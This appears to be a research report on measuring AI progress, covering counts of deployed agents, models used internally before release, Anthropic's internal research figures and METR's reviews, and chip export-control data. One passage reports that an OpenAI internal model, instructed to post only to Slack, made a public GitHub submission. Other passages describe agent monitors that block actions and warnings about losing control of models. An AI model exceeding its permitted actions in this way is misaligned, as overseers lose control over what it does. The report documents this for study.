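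Business surveys give higher figures. Staufer and colleagues cite McKinsey's 2025 survey, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. Respondents could have said this even if only one employee had briefly tried an agent.

The market research firm IDC asked about a more advanced stage of adoption and still got a higher figure. By July 2026, 95.4% of enterprises in its survey had deployed agents, in an average of 11 workflows, according to IT-Online's *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029* (2026). The later date probably explains some of the difference, and IDC may have surveyed larger or keener firms. IDC also counts workflows, a different unit, so a workflow that produces a monthly report counts the same as one that answers every customer email.

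### Two direct counts

Direct counts of AI agents are rare because they depend on the records of whoever runs the agents. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that, as of August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any given time on its most-used internal platform. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic also analysed more than a billion decisions that agents made in August.

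As a rough check, if all the decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each made about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds. That pace is believable for working software and suggests that most of the 30,000 were active. If the billion decisions include some made by agents on other platforms, the pace was slower.

The figure of 30,000 excludes agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and all of its customers' agents. The press accounts don't specify whether it includes agents started by other agents, or how much the number varies during the day.

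The other count is for a single evaluation at OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) from 7 to 13 July 2026 (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The count covers only agents involved in the incident the two groups were investigating, so the evaluation could have included more. It is also a total for a week, whereas Anthropic's figure is for agents running at once, so the two figures don't show which company ran more.

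No public series appears to count the AI agents running worldwide or in any country. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic plans to publish its new measurements regularly, which could produce a series for one platform at one company. Anthropic has also suggested that other developers publish comparable figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that there are no standard methods for doing so.

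### 1.6 million agents with 17,000 owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how little a count of registrations can mean. By early February 2026, the site claimed more than 1.6 million registered agents. The security company Wiz inspected its database and found only about 17,000 human owners, according to Fortune (2026). That is about 94 agents per owner.

The Daily Wire reports that Gal Nagli, a researcher at Wiz, had himself registered about 500,000 of the roughly 1.5 million agents then on the site, a third of the total. Nagli said that anyone could register millions with a simple program because the site had no limit. Without his agents, the total would have been about one million, or roughly 60 per owner.

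Some of the rest may not have been AI agents. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) quotes Nagli as saying that the site couldn't distinguish an AI from "a human with a script". Even if every registration had been genuine, the total wouldn't show how many agents were running, since an owner could register an agent and never use it again.

### Forecasts of billions

IDC forecasts far larger numbers. It estimates that the world had 28.6 million active agents in 2025 and expects 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.2 billion in 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. IDC assumes the number will multiply by about 2.3 every year after 2026.

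IDC counts "daily active agents", a unit proposed by the founder of the Chinese technology company Baidu. It is meant to cover agents that enter a business process, complete tasks and create value on a given day. This is stricter than counting registrations, but someone has to decide what creates value. Baidu also sells AI products, so it benefits if the total looks large. The short definition leaves unclear whether 1,000 copies of the same configured agent count as one or 1,000.

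Microsoft announced in November 2026 that there were more than 50 million agents on Agent 365, its platform for organisations to manage their agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). That would be 63% of IDC's worldwide figure for the year. It seems likely that Microsoft's total includes many agents that don't work every day, although its share could be that large.

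The gap between IDC and another research firm, Gartner, is much harder to explain. Gartner expects the average Fortune 500 company to go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028, according to Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026). Together, the 500 companies would have had fewer than 7,500 agents in 2025, or under 0.03% of IDC's total for that year. The Fortune 500 includes many of the largest businesses in the United States, so IDC and Gartner are almost certainly counting different things. Gartner's 2025 figure may cover configured agents, but an average of 150,000 in 2028 would be easier to reach if it included copies or sessions. Nobody can check a forecast of 10,000-fold growth in three years without a stable definition of an agent.

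Computing power sets a limit on such forecasts. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027, based on projected shipments of the fast memory those chips need. The chips could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or billions using cheaper ones. These figures are estimates of capacity, which delays in building data centres could reduce, and the chips are also needed for other work.

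IDC's forecast of 2.2 billion agents would fit within that capacity, because an agent that is active every day doesn't have to run all day. If each one ran for ten minutes a day, only about 15 million would be running at once on average. So the forecast could be physically possible and still imply far less work than "billions of agents" suggests.

### Would tokens or compute be a better measure?

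Tokens are harder to inflate than registrations because processing them costs money. Developers already count them to bill customers. Nearly all the products in the 2025 AI Agent Index depend on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, so a few companies could supply much of the data. Outsiders can also estimate trends from computing capacity. A May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

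However, a token total would include much more than agent use. Stein cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to many developers' models, in which agents' use of tools accounted for about 15% of tokens by late 2025. Token counts also measure processing rather than results, so if the firm with 170 running agents switched to a model that did the same jobs with half the tokens, its agent use would appear to halve.

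Computing power has the advantage of depending on physical chips, which researchers already try to count. But the amount of agent work a chip can do keeps changing, so the number of agents could grow even if total computing power stayed the same.

A headcount has the opposite weakness, because it can rise when the amount of work doesn't. If the firm split each job among five agents, it would have 850 running instead of 170, though it might use about the same number of tokens. Headcounts also don't measure how long agents run. Nine agents that sorted emails for a minute would count the same as the nine in an April 2026 Anthropic experiment, which worked on a research problem for over 800 hours in total and cost roughly $18,000 in compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

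Counting agent-hours avoids that problem. The experiment cost about $22.50 per agent-hour. IDC puts enterprises' average monthly budget for running models at close to $118,000. That would buy about 5,200 agent-hours at the experiment's rate, enough to keep seven agents running day and night. The same budget would buy many more hours with cheaper models, so seven is only an illustration, but it gives a better sense of scale than "11 workflows".

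Agent-hours and tokens together would be more informative than a headcount for estimating how much work agents do. The headcount still matters for safety, because a security team needs to know how many agents can reach its systems and what each one is allowed to do. A token total doesn't show whether the tokens came from one agent or 1,000.

### Identifiers and registries

A reliable headcount would require a way to tell agents apart. One proposal is to give each agent an identifier that it presents to the websites and services it uses. Another is to keep a registry that links each identifier to a person or company responsible for the agent.

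OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent adds a cryptographic signature to each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues found no other product in their index that signed its requests. The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but counting sessions would also require a separate label for each session. If a session kept the same label across websites, companies could use it to track the person the agent works for.

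Some registries would exist only inside companies. Gartner advises organisations to keep a central inventory of their agents, listing each one's purpose, owner, permissions and tools. Employees can create agents without telling the IT department, so many organisations may not know how many they have. Wong (2026) warns in *Who's counting the agent army?* that the number of agents is growing faster than the controls to manage them.

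The choice of unit would matter as much for a public registry as it does for a count. The invented firm would have 50 entries if it registered its configured agents, but almost 1.5 million a year if it registered every session. What happened on Moltbook suggests the registry would also need to verify entries and limit how many one person could create. People who run open-weight models on their own machines could choose not to register.

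Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting may not be enough and that governments may need to set formal requirements. Governments could avoid most of the paperwork by asking large operators for totals, such as the average and highest number of agents running at once each month, counted under a common rule that includes helper agents.

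## Models that AI companies use before or without releasing them

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models at all. Trackers that date models by release therefore record the most advanced ones late. Epoch AI requires reliable documentation, so its database leaves out an unreleased model until someone describes it publicly.

### What a six-week delay hides

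The clearest dates are for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered its most capable model at the time of the announcement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company made an early version widely available for internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. Anthropic published the card on 7 April, so for 42 days a list of published models would have shown an older and weaker model as the company's best.

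The faster models improve, the more a delay hides. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, it grows by about 20% in 42 days and more than doubles in six months, so a tracker six months behind would show less than half the compute used in the largest current training runs.

The delay between a company's first use of a model and its release matters most when companies use new models to build the next ones. Suppose a company starts using model A in January, finishes model B with A's help in June, and releases A in July. In July a tracker would show A as the company's best model, although B already exists. Someone who dated A's influence from its release would also conclude that A couldn't have helped build B, because B was finished before A was released.

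Public tests of released models don't solve this problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires evidence from inside the companies.

Even a company's public safety documents can lag behind the models its staff use. The most capable model in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, but that same month Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, which the company later described as "significantly more capable".

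### Documented cases from 2026

All dates below are in 2026. Each is the latest possible date, so the model may have been in use or publicly known earlier. A dash means the date is unknown.

| Model | In internal use by | Publicly known by | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | 7 April, to selected partners only |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | About 20 May | About 20 May | Limited internal access on 20 July |
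| GPT-6 Astra | August | August | 3 September |
| OpenAI's model behind 722 mathematics manuscripts | September | September | Unreleased on 6 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | – | 28 September | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Anthropic's "Model 2", "Model 3" and "Model 4" | October, for at least one | 5 November | Unreleased on 5 November |

"Release" can be hard to define. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A tracker could reasonably record 7 April as the release date or record no release.

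OpenAI trained its long-horizon model to work on its own for long periods. Around May, the company announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, reports that the company paused internal access after the model behaved in unwanted ways, then added new monitoring and restored limited access "several weeks" before the post. The post doesn't give dates for the first use or the pause.

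That model also affected public research before OpenAI explained where the work had come from. During an internal test, its instructions were to post only to Slack, but it made a public GitHub submission with a method for training a small language model faster. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants in the public contest had already seen the method and used it in their own record-setting entries.

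OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* publicly named GPT-6 Astra as an upcoming model in August. OpenAI released it on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI said its staff had been using the model since "weeks before launch", which is too vague to calculate the delay between internal use and release.

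Less is known about OpenAI's other two models. The company published the 722 manuscripts on 6 October. *The Next Web* reported that the same unreleased model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

An outside assessment by the nonprofit METR revealed Anthropic's three models. They finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic gave METR codenames that differ from the names it uses internally, so outsiders may struggle to match the models to later products.

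Some of these entries could be the same model at different stages. For example, the long-horizon model and the one behind the manuscripts both came from OpenAI and did advanced mathematics. The table therefore can't be used to count the two companies' unreleased models.

### Why these cases aren't a fair sample

Every case in the table comes from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google DeepMind, xAI and Chinese developers may disclose less, so their absence doesn't show that they release their models sooner.

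The companies also had particular reasons to disclose these models. Anthropic was explaining why it had restricted one, while OpenAI described a safety problem it said it had dealt with and, in October, promoted results in mathematics. A company has little reason to publish the date its staff started using a model if an ordinary launch follows three months later.

The cases show that a six-week delay can happen and that both companies have internally used models that weren't available to the public, but not how long a typical delay is. Only Mythos Preview has exact dates for both internal use and release, and that release was restricted.

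Even with more dates, the average delay before release could be misleading because it would leave out models that haven't been released. Suppose a company used two models for six weeks each before releasing them, and has used a third for 30 weeks without releasing it. The average delay is six weeks for the released models but already 14 weeks for all three, and it will keep rising until the third is released.

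The cases are also weak evidence of how far ahead internal models are. When a company publishes an internal model's best mathematical results, they show that the model can do mathematics, but the model could still be worse than a released one at programming or following instructions.

### How Anthropic rated Claude's share of its research

Companies also publish some figures on how they use their models internally. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers how much of Anthropic's AI research and development Claude does, how the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

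The best-known figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the research and development work. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI could automate it. Epoch AI drew up the list of tasks from published research and brainstorming, and calls it a first attempt.

The top three levels matter most for Anthropic's figure:

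| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without human involvement | None |
| 4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises | 26% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |

The 64% follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. In February, the share at level 4 had been below 1%.

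Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which Mint reports were based on Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a difficulty. As with Anthropic's Economic Index, the ratings could be too favorable to Claude, especially if staff mentioned in Slack that Claude had finished a job but not how much of its work they had corrected. If the same model rated both months in the same way, the increase since February is better evidence than the 26% itself.

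The percentage can also rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose researchers do 100 tasks a week by themselves, and Claude then takes on 35 extra tasks that nobody would have had time for. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, but the researchers are doing as much as before. The extra tasks might be valuable, or they might be experiments that weren't worth a researcher's time.

The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the 26% were a share of the hours that people would otherwise have spent, and Claude cut those hours to zero, the same research would take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come from work that people still direct closely, or from research that people wouldn't otherwise have done.

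Anthropic's oversight figures indicate how heavily it uses its models. A monitor checks every action by the agents on the company's most-used internal platform. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, which means at least 21,000 blocks. Raj adds that a second system, which reviews agents' work afterwards, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Business Today reports that one or two per 1,000 are flagged, which implies that the system reviews 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

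A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses much of what they do. Outsiders would need to see some of the transcripts to know which. About 50 flagged cases a week reach a human.

Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-led research. Both figures come from a single week in July. Anthropic considers them conservative and notes that some safety research needs people's time more than computing power.

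### Research on internal use

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, set out the main concerns in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). Charlotte Stix and her colleagues argued that a company could use its best models to automate its own research, and so make rapid progress that nobody outside noticed. They warned that the company could lose control of its models, or gain a great deal of power without any check on it. They recommended that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and share some information about it with governments. The report discusses what could happen and doesn't measure how much companies use their models internally.

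Newer research uses evidence from inside a company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the breadth and framing of its questions. METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it.

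When METR reviewed the report, Anthropic let it read five passages missing from the public version and a private document that included the survey questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

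The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, a six-week delay in release hides about as much progress as an 11-week delay did before.

METR estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and it attributes the difference to newer models that weren't yet public, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, because METR's interval includes 1.7. But the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, whereas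 the faster progress continues when internal models are included.

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Researchers who follow only compute, as many trackers do, would therefore have missed it even if every developer had published accurate figures.

The causes are less certain. METR estimates that the use of AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration to the three unreleased models, but it began about nine months before the first of them finished training, so earlier models or something else must have started it.

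METR also points out that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving unusually fast, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it was. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

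The result matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but was less confident than for any earlier model. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks the November report suggests that Anthropic has now crossed it. But if AI caused 80% of the increase in the rate from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised it to only about 1.7. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold could therefore depend on whether the other causes count.

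### How much of the evidence is public

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but readers have to trust its judgement about what that material showed. METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the material.

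METR is reasonably, but not completely, independent of AI companies. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company trying to look good to METR would probably have stopped it from publishing that sentence.

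Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

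This is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but a weaker one to hide that a model exists or when staff began using it, because competitors can't learn how to build the model from either fact. Only six weeks after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic itself published the date. Announcing a model immediately could still hurt a company, since competitors might change their plans in response. Anthropic also had a financial interest in how people saw its progress, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public in November.

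Security is another reason to keep a model secret. A model that can break into computer systems is worth stealing, and news that one exists might attract thieves. OpenAI isolated Astra and similar models more strictly during development and encrypted their checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. But OpenAI had already named Astra publicly and described its cybersecurity abilities, so it evidently thought it could manage the risk.

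Another objection is that many internal models are unfinished versions that don't belong in a database. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model throughout training and, for some tests, also makes a "helpful only" version without safeguards. A tracker that listed 20 snapshots of one model would appear to show 20 new models. Many experimental models are also worse than the ones they were meant to replace.

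A tracker could avoid most of this clutter by listing only models that a company uses widely in its own work, and by treating all snapshots of a model as one entry. Some unfinished versions would still be worth listing. For example, Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview in February, and Anthropic reviewed it before they did because it worried that the model might damage the company's systems.

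## Who could close the gaps

Most of the numbers that trackers lack are already in somebody's records. Nvidia knows how many chips of each type it sells, cloud companies know who rents them, and AI companies know which models their staff use. Governments have begun to demand some of these records, mainly to enforce export controls and manage the risks of advanced models, but they will publish little of what they collect.

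| Missing number | Who has the data | Who can demand them | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to each country | Chip companies and resellers | US export control officials | Occasional releases by Congress |
| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Cloud providers | US officials, since November 2026 | Nothing routine |
| Location of chips after sale | Owners and, for some chips, Nvidia | US officials, for some exports | Court cases |
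| Training compute | Developers | The EU's AI Office | A list of the largest models |
| Internal models | Developers | California, in part | Yearly incident summaries |
| Private deployments | The organisations themselves | Statistical offices | Survey totals |
| Running agents | Platform operators | Nobody routinely | Company announcements |

### Customer records at cloud providers

The biggest new source of data on chips is a US rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, issued it as an interim final rule, which applies while the public can still comment on it.

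According to National Law Review (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit works out as:

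12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) ≈ 760 H100s

About 300 Blackwells would also reach the limit of 760 H100s, if each equals 2.5 H100s. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan would be around 50 times the limit. But 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could still perform about 1.9 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations in a year, nearly twice the EU's threshold for models with systemic risks.

The rule produces data because exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre that keeps its customers secret therefore risks losing its supply of chips.

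The checks must also identify a customer's indirect owners, so that a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a spin-off, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

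BIS will also receive monthly reports on some exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters normally need a licence for these countries, but not if the user is an American company. In that case, they must report the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports will cover most of the facts that Epoch AI now has to estimate from company accounts and satellite images.

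By late February, BIS should know about the largest lawful rentals by Chinese companies abroad. That could narrow King's range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e for these rentals. BIS still won't see smaller deals, which don't need a licence. The rule also doesn't appear to cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, because it works through exports.

The rule will also affect the rentals it helps to count. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has already cancelled a $150 million contract to lease Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. A low count of licensed rentals next year could mean that Chinese companies are renting less, or that they have moved to arrangements that are harder to see.

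### When licence data become public

Export licensing records are normally confidential, but on 19 November House Foreign Affairs Committee chair Brian Mast released records of applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000. US law lets the committee publish such records if it decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest", as Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*.

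These figures count approved orders but are easy to misread as deliveries. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) notes that the records mark them as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping this type of chip to China. If a tracker had added 879,000 chips to China's total, at about one H100e each, it would have raised Epoch AI's estimate of roughly 2 million H100e by more than 40%.

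Licence approvals have long been a poor guide to deliveries. When the committee released an earlier set of records, the Commerce Department replied that licences generally last four years and that companies don't fully use many of them, according to The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023).

These releases also depend on politics. Mast published the 2026 records during a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, and committee chairs have little reason to publish data that support the government's policy. Data published only when a politician wants to criticise somebody can't show a trend, even if each release is accurate.

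A separate BIS rule from January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, could add to the confidential records. According to one summary, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must, among other conditions, report how many of the same chips they have shipped within the United States and give BIS lists of intended remote users.

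### Two bills on chip smuggling

Neither of the two main smuggling bills in Congress had become law by early December 2026, but the Chip Security Act was much closer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March, and the Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last committee chair whose consent it needed agreed to put it in the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

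Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to require a way of detecting whether advanced chips sold abroad have gone to a banned destination. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which allowed up to a year for this and let the department choose among several methods, such as on-site audits and location signals. Chip companies would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

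How much the Act adds to what trackers know would depend on the method chosen. A location signal could cover every chip that can send one, while an audit covers only the sites that inspectors visit. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the text requires only "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move equipment before an inspector came. The objection is reasonable, but the passage she quotes would not stop the department from making unannounced visits.

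The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay people who report illegal exports. Whistleblowers whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. If a reseller's employee provided the information that led to the collection of a $100 million fine, they would therefore receive $10 million to $30 million.

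That kind of money could uncover cases that don't appear in customs records or satellite images. It would also make the number of known cases harder to interpret, because a rise after the law took effect could come from more reporting rather than more smuggling. Epoch AI would have to raise its assumed 25% detection rate by an unknown amount.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPU chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported the same day that Malaysia was only "considering" the law. The requirement is not yet in force, and the government expects to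 put the bill before Parliament in 2027.

The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty will apply only to chips under US export controls, which makes it narrower than it first sounded. A count of declared chips would therefore leave out Huawei's. The trade ministry also doesn't yet have details of the data centres' Chinese customers, because operators never had to provide them before and most have promised their clients confidentiality. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who uses the computers inside.

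Johari's statements show how little evidence the government has. On 12 November he said that some tenants had imported chips and then re-exported them. Six days later he said that Malaysia had not yet received evidence of tenants doing so in breach of US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. A register of imports would let officials check such claims if it recorded serial numbers. The Vanguard USA notes that Johari did not say whether the register would record them or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

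Electricity figures could expose a large mismatch between a data centre's power use and the number of chips its owner imported. If a company imported 20,000 chips and its data centre used only enough power for 2,000, officials would have a good reason to visit. The figures can't replace serial numbers, because a site's power use also depends on the type of chip and how heavily it is used.

### What signal delay can show

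One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal, and the chip replies with a digital signature that proves its identity. The signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that satellite positioning wouldn't work as well, because its signals don't get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

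In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

maximum distance = round trip in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

A 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment adds delay. Over a radio link, which is faster than fibre, the limit would be about 1,500 km.

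Whether 1,000 km is accurate enough depends on where the server is. A circle of that size around Kuala Lumpur doesn't reach China. But if a data centre is 150 km from the Chinese border, a server beside it would need to get a reply within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip hadn't crossed. Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside all their circles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond.

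An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive early, so a chip in China couldn't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur unless somebody copied its secret key onto another device there. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since a congested network can delay a message from a chip that is where it should be.

A missing reply is hard to interpret. The chip could be broken, switched off, behind a firewall, waiting in a warehouse or running in China without an internet connection. For Megaspeed, a location check might have found 86,000 chips in the right place and 50,000 that didn't respond, which someone would still have had to look for.

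Even knowing a chip's exact location wouldn't show who was using it or for what. As TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out, a Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia while every chip stays at its declared address. Location checks therefore can't replace checks on customers.

Chip companies have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, publicly called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did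 not respond to a request to confirm his account.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips. The software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so 100,000 is at most about 1.4% of its recent chips.

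The software reads data from each server and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software also uses signal delay. It works with Hopper chips but, according to TecnoAndroid, can cryptographically confirm that chips are genuine only if they are Blackwell or the newer Vera Rubin. Much of the known smuggling involves Hopper chips, so this is a serious gap.

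Nvidia has not announced a start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not disclosed any penalties. Neoclouds will be able to show the results to BIS during an inspection, but Nvidia has not offered to publish them, even as a total.

### Reporting on models and internal use

Laws on advanced models require developers to disclose some of what Epoch AI can't find for closed models, but mostly to officials. The main measures differ in what they collect:

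| Measure | What officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training compute on request, safety reports, serious incidents | Summary of training data, list of models with systemic risk |
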